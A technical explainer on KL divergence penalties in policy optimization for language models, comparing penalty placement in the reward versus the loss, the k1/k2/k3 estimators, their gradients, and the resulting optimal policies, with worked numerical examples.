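# Divergence penalties in policy optimization: in the reward or in the loss

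## What does the penalty do, and where can it be placed?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and an optimizer makes high-scoring actions more probable. Engineers often also want the system to stay close to an earlier version of itself or to keep some randomness in its choices. To achieve this, they use a divergence penalty, which grows as the system's probabilities move away from a chosen comparison. They can subtract the penalty from the reward, so that drift lowers the score like any other bad outcome, or add it to the training loss as a separate term and differentiate it directly. The best-known algorithms for training language models differ in where they place the penalty, and the choice can change what the model learns.

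### Policy, reward and gradient

A language model's policy π gives the probability π(y|x) of each response y to a prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this probability is a product of token probabilities. A reward r scores the finished response. It may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Training against such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

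The optimizer cannot differentiate through the act of sampling a response. It relies instead on the policy gradient, which follows from the identity ∇π = π ∇log π:

∇E[r] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r ∇log π]

The trainer samples responses, computes the parameter change that would make each one more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward does not change the average gradient, because E[b ∇log π] = b ∇Σπ = b ∇1 = 0, and a good baseline removes much of the noise from the gradient estimate. The difference r − b, called the advantage, measures how much better the response did than expected.

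Suppose a model summarizing a hotel review can give only two responses, a plain summary with probability 0.9 and a gushing one with probability 0.1. The reward model overrates cheerful words, so it scores the plain summary 0 and the gushing one 1. With the average reward, 0.1, as the baseline, the advantages are −0.1 and 0.9. Every update moves probability toward the gushing summary, and nothing in the gradient stops this before the plain summary's probability is close to zero.

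### The penalized objective

The usual remedy is to pick a reference policy π_ref, typically a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and to maximize

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The penalty coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and drift. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the policy that maximizes this objective:

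π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

In the hotel example, the gushing summary has a probability of 0.23 when β = 1 and 0.86 when β = 0.25, and the probability approaches one as β goes to zero. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, starts from the same formula.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah et al., 2025) lists the standard reasons for the penalty. One is to prevent over-optimization of a faulty reward, as with the cheerful words above. A reward model learns from a limited range of text, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves further from that range. Another is to prevent language drift, where the score keeps rising but the text stops reading like language. Ziegler and colleagues explicitly relied on the penalty for this because their human raters judged only style, so the KL term had to keep the text coherent and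 on topic. When they let the policy move further from the original model, it got more reward but wrote less natural text.

The third reason is forgetting, the loss of abilities that the new reward does not measure. Lambert's *Lecture 10* cites experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task's data, predicted forgetting on older tasks with an R² of 0.96. But the same work found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to settle on solutions close to the original model even without an explicit penalty.

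KL is not symmetric. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the trained policy's samples, and forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's. A policy that always writes the plain hotel summary has a reverse KL of only log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11, since it never does anything the reference finds unusual. Its forward KL is infinite, because the reference sometimes gushes and this policy never does. Reverse KL therefore charges for new behavior and is lenient about dropped behavior. (Some papers swap the two names; here reverse KL always means KL(π‖π_ref).)

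An entropy bonus, the older device for keeping a policy random, is a special case. Entropy H(π) is the average of −log π. If the reference gives each of N actions the probability 1/N, then

KL(π‖uniform) = E[log π] + log N = log N − H(π)

and subtracting β times this KL is the same as adding β H(π) and subtracting the constant β log N at every step. Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, note the equivalence "up to a constant". They also question whether the uniform policy is a sensible target when there are very many actions. For the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, the model Ziegler and colleagues used, log N is about 10.8. The constant is harmless when every episode has the same length. When the policy decides when to stop, a uniform reference also charges it about 10.8β for each further token, which an entropy bonus does not do.

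### Estimating the divergence from samples

Computing KL(π‖π_ref) exactly means summing over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write continuations of 24 tokens, which already allows more than 10^112 of them. Trainers therefore estimate the divergence from the responses they have sampled anyway. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described the three estimators in common use. With u = π_ref/π for a sampled response or token, they are:

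- k1 = −log u
- k2 = (log u)²/2
- k3 = u − 1 − log u

Suppose training has brought the hotel policy to even odds, against a reference of 0.9 and 0.1:

| | u | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary sampled | 1.8 | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Gushing summary sampled | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Average under the policy | | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The true KL is 0.51. k1 has the right average but is negative for one of the two samples, although a KL divergence is never negative. k2 is never negative, but its average here is more than 40 percent too high. k3 has the right average and is never negative, because log u ≤ u − 1. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains k3 as k1 plus a control variate. The added term, u − 1, averages to zero under the policy and tends to offset k1's variation.

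How much this helps depends on the distributions. Schulman tried two normal distributions with means 0.1 apart and found that the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was only 0.2 percent. With the means one unit apart, k2's bias rose to 25 percent, while k3 stayed unbiased and had the lowest standard deviation of the three. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that k3 is not guaranteed to have lower variance than k1 in general. Its variance can even be unbounded, because the ratio u becomes enormous when the policy samples something that is very rare under the policy but not under the reference. The paper proposes an estimator that computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary for the next token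 at each prefix of a sampled response, instead of using only the sampled token. This estimator is unbiased and never has higher variance than k1.

The discussion above covers only the estimators' values. An accurate estimate of the divergence may not have an accurate gradient, and the gradient depends on whether the penalty is in the reward or in the loss.

### The two placements

In pseudocode, with one log-probability per sampled token:

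```
logp     = policy.logprob(tokens)        # gradients flow through this
logp_ref = reference.logprob(tokens)     # frozen model, a constant

# Penalty in the reward
kl   = stop_gradient(logp - logp_ref)    # k1, now a plain number
A    = advantage(reward - beta * kl)     # returns minus a baseline
loss = -mean(stop_gradient(A) * logp)

# Penalty in the loss
A     = advantage(reward)                # no penalty in here
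log_u = logp_ref - logp
kl    = exp(log_u) - 1 - log_u           # k3, no stop-gradient
loss  = -mean(stop_gradient(A) * logp) + beta * mean(kl)
```

The stop-gradient instruction makes the software treat a computed quantity as a constant when it differentiates. In the reward-side version, the penalty is subtracted from the score, so it affects the parameters only by changing the advantage of the sampled tokens. In the loss-side version, the advantage doesn't include the penalty, which instead acts through its own derivative with respect to the policy's log-probabilities. The code above pairs k1 with the reward and k3 with the loss because the familiar algorithms do, but either estimator can go in either place.

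### From melodies to GRPO

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) was an early method for keeping a sequence model close to a fixed pretrained copy of itself. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory while penalizing KL divergence from the original. They argued that hand-written rewards are incomplete and often untrustworthy, and that earlier attempts to combine pretraining with reinforcement learning had let the reinforcement learning overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. They used variants of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, rather than a policy gradient. One variant added only the pretrained model's log-probability to the reward. This omits the −log π half of the KL penalty, which is the entropy term, so the optimal policy becomes deterministic.

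Ziegler and colleagues brought the idea to large language models and human preferences. They trained on the modified reward r − β log(π/π_ref), which puts the penalty in the reward and uses k1. Runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they set a target KL (10 nats for the sentiment task, 6 for descriptive writing) and used a controller to adjust β after each batch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, kept the penalty in the reward and applied it at each token "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". It also mixed in ordinary pretraining gradients, weighted by a second coefficient, to repair drops in performance on public language benchmarks that the penalty alone had evidently not prevented.

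These language-model projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In RLHF, the policy writes a response, and the reference model computes the probability of the same tokens. Each token receives a reward of −β log(π/π_ref), and the last one also receives the reward model's score. A value network, usually about as large as the policy, predicts the return-to-go from each position, which is the sum of the remaining rewards, penalties included. A token's advantage measures how far the outcome departed from that prediction. PPO then takes several gradient steps on the same batch, weighting each token by the importance ratio, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push this ratio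 outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2.

Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* to remove the value network, which takes up memory and is hard to train when only the last token earns a score. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, 64 in their experiments, and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward as a baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which has side effects of its own, and gives every token in a response the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping rule but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, using the k3 estimator with β = 0.04. Shao and colleagues explain the move in half a sentence, as "avoiding complicating the calculation" of the advantage. If the penalty were in the reward, each response's penalty would enter the group average and standard deviation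 along with its score. They don't claim there that a loss-side penalty yields a better policy. GRPO became the standard method for training on mathematics and code, and the loss-side penalty spread with it.

### Fixed reference and previous iterate

PPO as originally published had no reference policy in the sense used so far. Its loss did include a KL penalty, KL(π_old‖π), which is often confused with the penalty toward a reference policy. Here π_old is the policy that collected the current batch. The penalty was meant to keep a single update from moving the policy too far on data that was about to become stale. After each update, π_old is set to the new policy, so the penalty starts again from zero.

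In the hotel example, with β = 1 and a fixed reference, the best policy gushes with probability 0.23, however long training lasts. If the reference is instead the previous policy, and the penalized problem is solved exactly at each round, every round multiplies the odds by exp(r/β). After n rounds the policy is proportional to π_0 · exp(n r/β). The probability of gushing is 0.23 after one round, 0.45 after two and 0.94 after five, and it approaches 1. Penalizing divergence from the previous policy therefore slows training but doesn't change the policy it converges to. (The calculation uses reverse KL for simplicity. PPO's penalty uses the other direction, but it too vanishes once the policy stops changing.) *Sequence Tutor* made the same distinction between earlier methods, noting that one penalized divergence from the previous policy and so still solved the original problem, with more cautious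 updates. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise separates a moving prior, which limits the change at each iteration, from a fixed one, which shapes the final solution.

Clipping belongs with the previous-iterate penalties because its limit moves with each batch. If the gushing summary starts at a probability of 0.1 and the band ends at a ratio of 1.2, its gradient disappears once the probability passes 0.12. The limit rises to 0.144 in the next batch and to 0.89 by the twelfth. Schulman and colleagues (2017) compared clipping with KL penalties on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. Clipping scored 0.82 at its best setting, against 0.74 for a KL penalty with an adaptive coefficient and 0.72 with a fixed one. Without clipping or a penalty, the score was −0.39. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger,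 2026) later showed that a KL penalty reproduces the gradient of clipping exactly if its coefficient can vary from sample to sample, switching on at the edge of the band. On five control tasks, the two methods' training curves were indistinguishable. Clipping's advantage in the 2017 comparison therefore probably came from switching sample by sample, since the KL versions applied one coefficient to the whole batch.

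Typical RLHF runs, like GRPO, use both clipping against the last policy and a KL penalty against a fixed reference. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* holds the reference fixed for many steps, then replaces it with the current policy, so the penalty does not apply to the total drift over a long run.

Lambert reports that several 2026 training recipes for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty to a fixed reference. In the TMax recipe, which Lambert helped develop, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero. These recipes omit the penalty partly because they check answers with a program, which is harder to exploit than a reward model. They still limit the gap between the policy and the one that generated the samples, because long interactions and delayed updates make this gap the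 more frequent cause of failed runs.

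## Do the two placements give the same gradient?

The two placements give different gradients if the estimator stays the same. Moving k1 from the reward to the loss makes the penalty's expected gradient zero, and moving k3 changes what it penalizes. But k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss produce the same update for every sample. For simplicity, the derivations below treat a whole response as one decision and assume every sample comes from the current policy.

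### Two parts of one derivative

Let k(y) be any of the three estimators, evaluated on a response y. Its average under the policy is Σ π(y) k(y). The policy's parameters enter this sum twice: through the probability π(y), and through k(y), which contains the ratio of π to π_ref. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

∇E[k] = Σ π(y) ∇k(y) + Σ k(y) ∇π(y) = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

The term E[∇k], the direct part, measures how the penalty on a given response changes with the parameters. The term E[k ∇log π], the sampling part, measures how the average penalty changes because some responses become more frequent and others rarer. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states the same identity for any quantity that depends on the policy's parameters.

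A loss-side penalty supplies only the direct part of the gradient. The software differentiates the average of k over responses already sampled from the policy, treating the batch as fixed even though different parameters would have produced a different one. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the error as swapping a gradient and an expectation that do not commute.

A penalty in the reward supplies only the sampling part of the gradient. The stop-gradient treats k as a constant, and the policy gradient multiplies it by ∇log π, as it does with any reward. For an ordinary reward this is the whole derivative, because the score of a finished response does not depend on the policy's parameters, whereas a KL estimate does.

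This problem arises only because the samples come from the policy being trained. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) points out that when the sampling distribution is fixed, the gradient has no sampling part to omit. A trainer who draws responses from the reference model can therefore estimate forward KL with k1 or k3, differentiate the estimate directly, and get the right gradient on average.

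### The estimators in each place

**k1.** Since k1 = log π − log π_ref and the reference is frozen, ∇k1 = ∇log π. This averages to zero, by the same identity that makes baselines harmless. The direct part vanishes, and the sampling part is the entire gradient of reverse KL:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π/π_ref) ∇log π]

So k1 in the reward gives the exact gradient in expectation. In the loss, k1 contributes only the term that averages to zero, so it adds only noise. The reference model drops out of the derivative, so changing it would not change any update. The combined loss for one sample is −A log π + β log π, or −(A − β) log π, which lowers every advantage by β. If the advantages were already well centered, this only makes the baseline worse.

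**k2.** Differentiating (log(π/π_ref))²/2 gives log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, which is what k1 contributes from the reward on every sample, not just on average. Although k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, its gradient in the loss is an unbiased estimate of the reverse-KL gradient. This is possible because the loss omits the sampling term that the gradient of k2's average would include.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are equivalent, and present this as previously unrecognized. However, *KDRL* (2025) and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* had already shown the main step, that k2's derivative is an unbiased estimate of the reverse-KL gradient.

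**k3.** With u = π_ref/π, the derivative of u − 1 − log u is (1 − u) ∇log π. The 1 averages to zero, leaving

−E[u ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

In the loss, then, the value of k3 is an unbiased estimate of reverse KL, but its gradient is that of forward KL, which Tang and Munos call the reverse KL. In the reward, k3 contributes k1 ∇log π plus (u − 1) ∇log π. The k1 term gives the reverse-KL gradient and, by the calculation above, the extra term averages to minus the forward-KL gradient. So k3 in the reward penalizes reverse KL while rewarding forward KL.

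An unbiased estimator placed in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient, so it is correct on average, as *A Comedy of Estimators* notes. For k3, the two multipliers on ∇log π are u − 1 − log u and 1 − u, which add up to −log u, so every sample gives the same gradient as k1 in the reward. Using k1 in both places is also correct on average, but its loss term adds only noise. Using k2 in both places follows the gradient of k2's own average, which is not a KL divergence because k2 is biased.

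A trainer can get both parts from a single loss term by multiplying the estimator by a ratio that always equals 1 but has a derivative:

```
ratio = exp(logp - stop_gradient(logp))   # value 1, gradient of logp
loss  = policy_loss + beta * mean(ratio * k3)
```

Zhang and colleagues derive their correction to GRPO's penalty from the more general form of this ratio, the importance ratio for samples from an older policy.

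### A check with two summaries

We can check the formulas with the hotel example. The policy is again at even odds, the reference's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the single parameter is the log-odds of gushing. ∇log π is then 0.5 for the gushing summary and −0.5 for the plain one.

With k1 in the reward, a gushing sample contributes 1.61 × 0.5 = 0.805 and a plain sample contributes −0.59 × −0.5 = 0.294. Their average is 0.549. The gradient of the exact KL is p(1 − p) log(9p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of gushing. At p = 0.5 this is also 0.549. The trainer moves against the gradient of the penalty, so a positive value pushes the policy away from gushing and back toward the reference.

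| Estimator and placement | Multiplier on ∇log π | Average gradient | At even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | log(π/π_ref) | reverse KL | 0.549 |
| k1 in loss | 1 | zero | 0 |
| k2 in reward | (log(π/π_ref))²/2 | neither KL | 0.281 |
| k2 in loss | log(π/π_ref) | reverse KL | 0.549 |
| k3 in reward | u − 1 − log u | reverse KL minus forward KL | 0.149 |
| k3 in loss | 1 − u | forward KL | 0.400 |
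| k1 in both | 1 + log(π/π_ref) | reverse KL | 0.549 |
| k3 in both | log(π/π_ref) | reverse KL | 0.549 |

At even odds all the working combinations at least push the right way. That changes as the policy moves:

| Policy's probability of gushing | k1 in reward, k2 in loss | k3 in loss | k3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.033 | −0.080 | 0.047 |
| 0.12 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.400 | 0.149 |
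| 0.9 | 0.396 | 0.800 | −0.404 |

Close to the reference, k3 in the reward has little effect because the forward and reverse gradients nearly cancel. Once the policy gushes more than about 73 percent of the time, the penalty pushes it further from the reference instead of back toward it. The same happens when the policy gushes too rarely, as in the top row.

The cause is that k3 is never negative, a property that makes it attractive as an estimate. A penalty in the reward can make a neglected response more likely only if it is smaller for that response than for the others. k1 meets this condition because it is negative, and so acts as a bonus, for any response that has become rarer than it was under the reference. k3 penalizes deviation in either direction. At 0.9, its penalty is 5.80 for the plain summary and 1.31 for the gushing one, so the update makes the plain summary even rarer. k2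 in the reward has a similar defect, since at 0.9 its penalty is 2.41 for both summaries and its average push is zero. k3's push in the wrong direction is a plausible reason why using it in the reward made language-model training collapse in the experiments of *A Comedy of Estimators*.

### How hard each sample pushes

In the loss, k2 and k3 both pull the policy toward the reference, and their gradients differ only in the multiplier on ∇log π. The multiplier is log(π/π_ref) for k2 (and for k1 in the reward) and 1 − π_ref/π for k3. Liu and colleagues describe the k3 multiplier as a first-order approximation of the logarithm. At π/π_ref = 1.1, the two multipliers are nearly equal, at 0.095 for k2 and 0.091 for k3.

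The logarithm and the k3 multiplier differ more as the policy moves further from the reference, and the gap is larger when a response has become rarer. For a response that the policy has made 100 times likelier than the reference did, the logarithm is 4.6 and the k3 multiplier is 0.99, which can never exceed 1. For a response made 100 times rarer, the logarithm is −4.6 and the k3 multiplier is −99. Liu and colleagues conclude that k3 in the loss restrains the policy too weakly where it has become overconfident, which they expect late in training, and risks explosive updates where the policy now rarely produces a response that was likely under the reference.

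The second half of this criticism needs qualifying, because a multiplier of −99 applies only to samples that almost never occur. Suppose the hotel policy gushes once in a thousand responses, against the reference's one in ten. The average gradient of k3 in the loss is then a modest −0.099, while the reverse-KL gradient is −0.0047, about 20 times weaker. Forward KL is supposed to push hard here, since it penalizes the policy for dropping behavior. But nearly all of the push comes from the one gushing sample in a thousand. Most batches contain no such sample and barely correct the policy, and an occasional batch corrects it sharply.

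The variance of the multipliers measures this. Liu and colleagues prove that for k3 this variance equals the chi-squared divergence between the reference and the policy, which is 9.8 in this example. The variance of log(π/π_ref) is 0.022. A similar problem occurred in training diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that k3 in the loss produced rare, extreme gradient spikes that derailed training, while training with k2 remained stable.

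Liu and colleagues derive a third multiplier, π − π_ref, from the squared difference between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's. It always lies between −1 and 1, which puts a hard limit on each sample's weight in the gradient.

### Measuring the error

Two papers compared these gradients with exact ones on problems small enough to solve. Tang and Munos used a bandit, a one-step problem, with 100 actions. They drew the reference policy's logits (the scores that a softmax converts into probabilities) from a normal distribution, added a second random draw to get the trained policy's logits, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

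As the number of samples per estimate grew, the error of the correct estimator, log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, kept falling. The errors of k1 and k3 in the loss leveled off, since averaging more samples removes noise but not bias. Tang and Munos then used each gradient without a reward, with four samples per step, to move a policy toward a distant target. The correct estimator reduced the reverse KL, and k3 in the loss reduced it more slowly. With k1 in the loss the divergence increased, probably because updates that average to zero still move the parameters at random. With a reward added, k3 in the loss settled on a different policy from the intended one.

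*A Comedy of Estimators* repeated the exercise with sequences. Its toy model generates a string of zeros and ones, where the probability that the next digit is a one depends on the number of ones so far and two adjustable parameters. The reverse KL between two such models and its gradient both have exact formulas. Over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, k1 in the reward had low bias. k1 in the loss had fairly low variance but high bias, because its expected gradient is zero while the true gradient is not. k3 had high bias and high variance in both places.

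k1 in the loss can have low variance and still be noise, because its multiplier is always 1, whereas the correct multiplier is large when the two models are far apart and close to zero when they nearly agree. The noise is therefore most harmful, relative to a correct penalty, early in training, when the policy is still close to the reference. The sequence test is also a harder test of k3 than the bandit was, because the paper computes k3 separately for each digit. In the loss, k3 therefore misses the effect of early digits on later penalties, in addition to confusing the two directions of KL.

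### Reducing the noise

A correct gradient can still be noisy. Putting the penalty in the reward can reduce this noise because the baseline then applies to the penalty as well as the reward. Tang and Munos note that the true KL is a nearly optimal baseline for the penalty. In the hotel example at even odds, it removes all the noise. Subtracting the true KL, 0.51, from k1 gives 1.10 for a gushing sample and −1.10 for a plain one, and each then contributes 0.549 to the gradient. Without the baseline, the contributions are 0.805 and 0.294. k2 in the loss has no baseline unless the engineer adds one, so its gradient matches that of k1 in the reward sample for sample only before baselines are applied.

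The baseline can slightly weaken the penalty. If the baseline is the average over a group of N responses, it includes each response's own penalty, so subtracting it cancels part of that penalty. A lemma in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) implies that this scales the average penalty gradient by (N − 1)/N, a reduction of less than 2 percent for a group of 64. Leaving each response out of its own baseline avoids this reduction.

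A more thorough remedy is to compute the KL exactly wherever the trainer can list every option, and differentiate the result. The probabilities then appear explicitly in the loss, so the software differentiates both factors of π(y) k(y). Listing every option is easy for two summaries and impossible for all possible responses, but it is feasible for the next token. Amini and colleagues extend their whole-vocabulary estimator, an example of Rao–Blackwellization, from the KL's value to its gradient. They prove that its expected squared error is never greater than that of the sampled gradient log(π/π_ref) ∇log π. The earlier tokens are still sampled, so their formula keeps a sampling term for the text so far that would be missing if the trainer differentiated only the exact next-token KL.

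Amini and colleagues also measured the value estimators on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive movie reviews, whose KL from its starting point was 6.76. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 0.11 for the Rao–Blackwellized version. For k3 it was 2.54, and the average was too low, at 6.28. They trace this to negative reviews, which the starting model often wrote and the trained one almost never does, and these rare samples also make k3's gradient erratic.

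Computing the exact sum takes extra memory, since the trainer must keep probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. In *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) sum over only the most probable tokens and report that the result closely tracks the exact sum.

### Is k3 in the loss a mistake?

GRPO's published objective uses reverse KL as the penalty, but k3 in the loss does not implement it, so Tang and Munos call the implementation a bug. Their best argument is about the term u − 1, which Schulman added to k1 to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by any number λ leaves the estimate of reverse KL unbiased, but the gradient in the loss becomes λ times the forward-KL gradient. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears, and at λ = 2 it doubles. So λ, which should affect only the noise in the estimate,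 determines how strongly the trainer regularizes the policy. Tang and Munos call the regularizing effect "completely incidental".

Liu and colleagues agree that the choice comes from confusing estimating a value with supplying a gradient, though they allow that a weaker penalty on likely responses may sometimes help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, warns that nearly every GRPO implementation gets this wrong. It recommends putting the KL in the reward and recording the estimator and its placement with every run. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) keeps the penalty in the loss but uses a term with k3's value for monitoring and k2's gradient for training.

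Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of the KL as a design choice and derive losses for both forward and reverse KL. They identify k3 with a generalized KL for distributions that need not sum to one. But they too find that GRPO's penalty, as published, lacks the importance ratio that the stated objective requires.

It is fair to call the mismatch between GRPO's code and its formula a bug, but that does not settle whether forward KL is a worse penalty. A designer who worries about a model losing abilities might prefer forward KL, since it penalizes the policy for dropping behavior. That designer would do better to choose it explicitly and set its strength through β alone. The mistake probably went unnoticed for so long because it makes almost no visible difference when the policy is close to the reference.

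## Does the placement change which policy is optimal?

Moving the penalty doesn't by itself change the optimal policy. Training with the exact reverse-KL gradient leads to the same policy whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss. The optimum changes only if the move changes what the estimator penalizes. This happens with k3, which has a different optimum in the loss and none in the reward.

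### The reverse-KL optimum

Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per response and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so it can represent any distribution. Each sampled response y contributes c(y) ∇log π(y) to the update, where the multiplier c combines the reward and the penalty. The expected update to y's score is then proportional to π(y)(c(y) − E[c]), which raises the score if y's multiplier is above average and lowers it if below. The policy stops changing only when every response it still produces has the same multiplier.

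For k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss, the multiplier is r − β log(π/π_ref). Setting it equal to a constant C and solving for π gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − C)/β)

This is the exponential formula that Ziegler and colleagues used, with C chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, prove that it is the maximum by computing how far an arbitrary policy is from π*. With Z = Σ π_ref exp(r/β),

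KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging turns the penalized objective into

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Because β log Z does not depend on the policy, maximizing the objective means minimizing the divergence from π*, which is zero only when π = π*. So there is exactly one optimum, and every combination with the exact reverse-KL gradient leads to it: k1 in the reward, k2 in the loss, or k3 in both at once. k1 in the loss adds only noise to the gradient, so the optimum is the same as without a penalty.

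*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. When a policy makes several decisions in a row, the reward in the formula must also account for later rewards and penalties, which complicates the comparison of placements.

### The forward-KL optimum

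With k3 in the loss, the multiplier is r − β(1 − π_ref/π). Setting this equal to a constant, and absorbing the lone β into that constant, gives r + β π_ref/π = λ, or

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

Every probability must be positive, so λ has to exceed the highest reward. As λ increases from that reward, the sum of the probabilities falls continuously from infinity toward zero, so exactly one value of λ makes the sum equal to one. The resulting policy maximizes E[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π), because this objective is concave in the probabilities and so has no other peaks. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos credit the formula to a 2020 tree search paper by Grill and colleagues, who find λ by binary search.

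Take a math question that the reference model answers correctly one time in ten. The correct answer earns a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.1. Under reverse KL, the correct answer's weight is 0.1 × e^10 ≈ 2,203 and the wrong answers' weight is 0.9, so wrong answers keep 0.04 percent of the probability. Under forward KL, λ has to satisfy

0.01/(λ − 1) + 0.09/λ = 1

The solution is λ ≈ 1.011, so the probability of a wrong answer is 0.09/1.011, or 8.9 percent. If an engineer writes down the reverse-KL objective but puts k3 in the loss, the optimal policy is therefore right 91 percent of the time instead of 99.96 percent.

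The gap depends on β:

| β | Wrong answers, reverse KL | Wrong answers, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.06% | 89.02% |
| 1 | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| 0.3 | 24.3% | 25.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 8.9% |
| 0.04 | about 10⁻⁸% | 3.6% |

Forward KL restrains the policy slightly less than reverse KL when β is large, but much more when β is small, because its penalty grows without bound as the policy's probability of any output the reference can produce approaches zero. For small β, the wrong answers' share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL and like exp(−1/β) under reverse KL. The last row uses the coefficient from *DeepSeekMath*, but GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so its optimum differs from those shown.

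When there are only two reward levels, forward and reverse KL give the same kind of policy. Each multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by one number and that of every wrong answer by another. In the example, reverse KL with β = 0.22 gives the same policy as forward KL with β = 0.1. But no single conversion between the two β values works for a whole training set, because reverse KL multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every question, while the forward-KL factor depends on how often the reference answers correctly. With β = 0.1, the forward-KL factor is 92 for the example question and 20 for one that the reference answers correctly half the time. The forward-KL penalty also stays small when a rare response becomes common, which matters when the reward for that response is a mistake.

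### k3 in the reward has no optimum

The average gradient of k3 in the reward is that of reverse KL minus forward KL. A trainer who uses it is in effect maximizing

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π_ref‖π)

The last term contains −π_ref(y) log π(y) for every response y. If the reference sometimes gives a response y, this term goes to infinity as π(y) approaches zero. The reverse-KL term can't offset this growth, because it never exceeds log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 in the example, so the objective has no maximum.

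In the math example, the combined penalty is −1.6 once wrong answers are down to 1 percent, so it is already a bonus. At one wrong answer in a million it is −9.8, and each further tenfold cut lowers it by another 2.07. The objective also becomes infinite if the correct answer's probability goes to zero, so the policy can be pushed to eliminate the correct answer as well as the wrong ones. With β = 0.1, once the correct answer's probability falls below about 0.7 percent, the penalty outweighs the reward of 1 and drives that probability toward zero.

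The noise also gets worse. If the policy has cut the probability of a wrong answer to one in a million and then samples one, k3 is about 900,000, and the trainer subtracts 90,000 from a reward that is otherwise 0 or 1. One such sample would dominate its batch, and this may also have contributed to the training collapse in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

### Measuring the distance to each optimum

Tang and Munos tested the two formulas on their 100-action bandit. They drew the rewards from a normal distribution, started the policy at the reference, and combined the policy gradient for the reward with each version of the KL gradient. They computed the reverse-KL optimum exactly and tracked the policy's divergence from it, relative to its starting value, over 100 repetitions.

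With the correct gradient, the policy moved toward the optimum and leveled off a short distance from it. Larger samples reduced this distance, so noisy updates with a fixed step size probably caused it. With k1 or k3 in the loss, the policy ended up no closer to the reverse-KL optimum. For k3, the distance leveled off at a higher value, and larger samples did not remove it.

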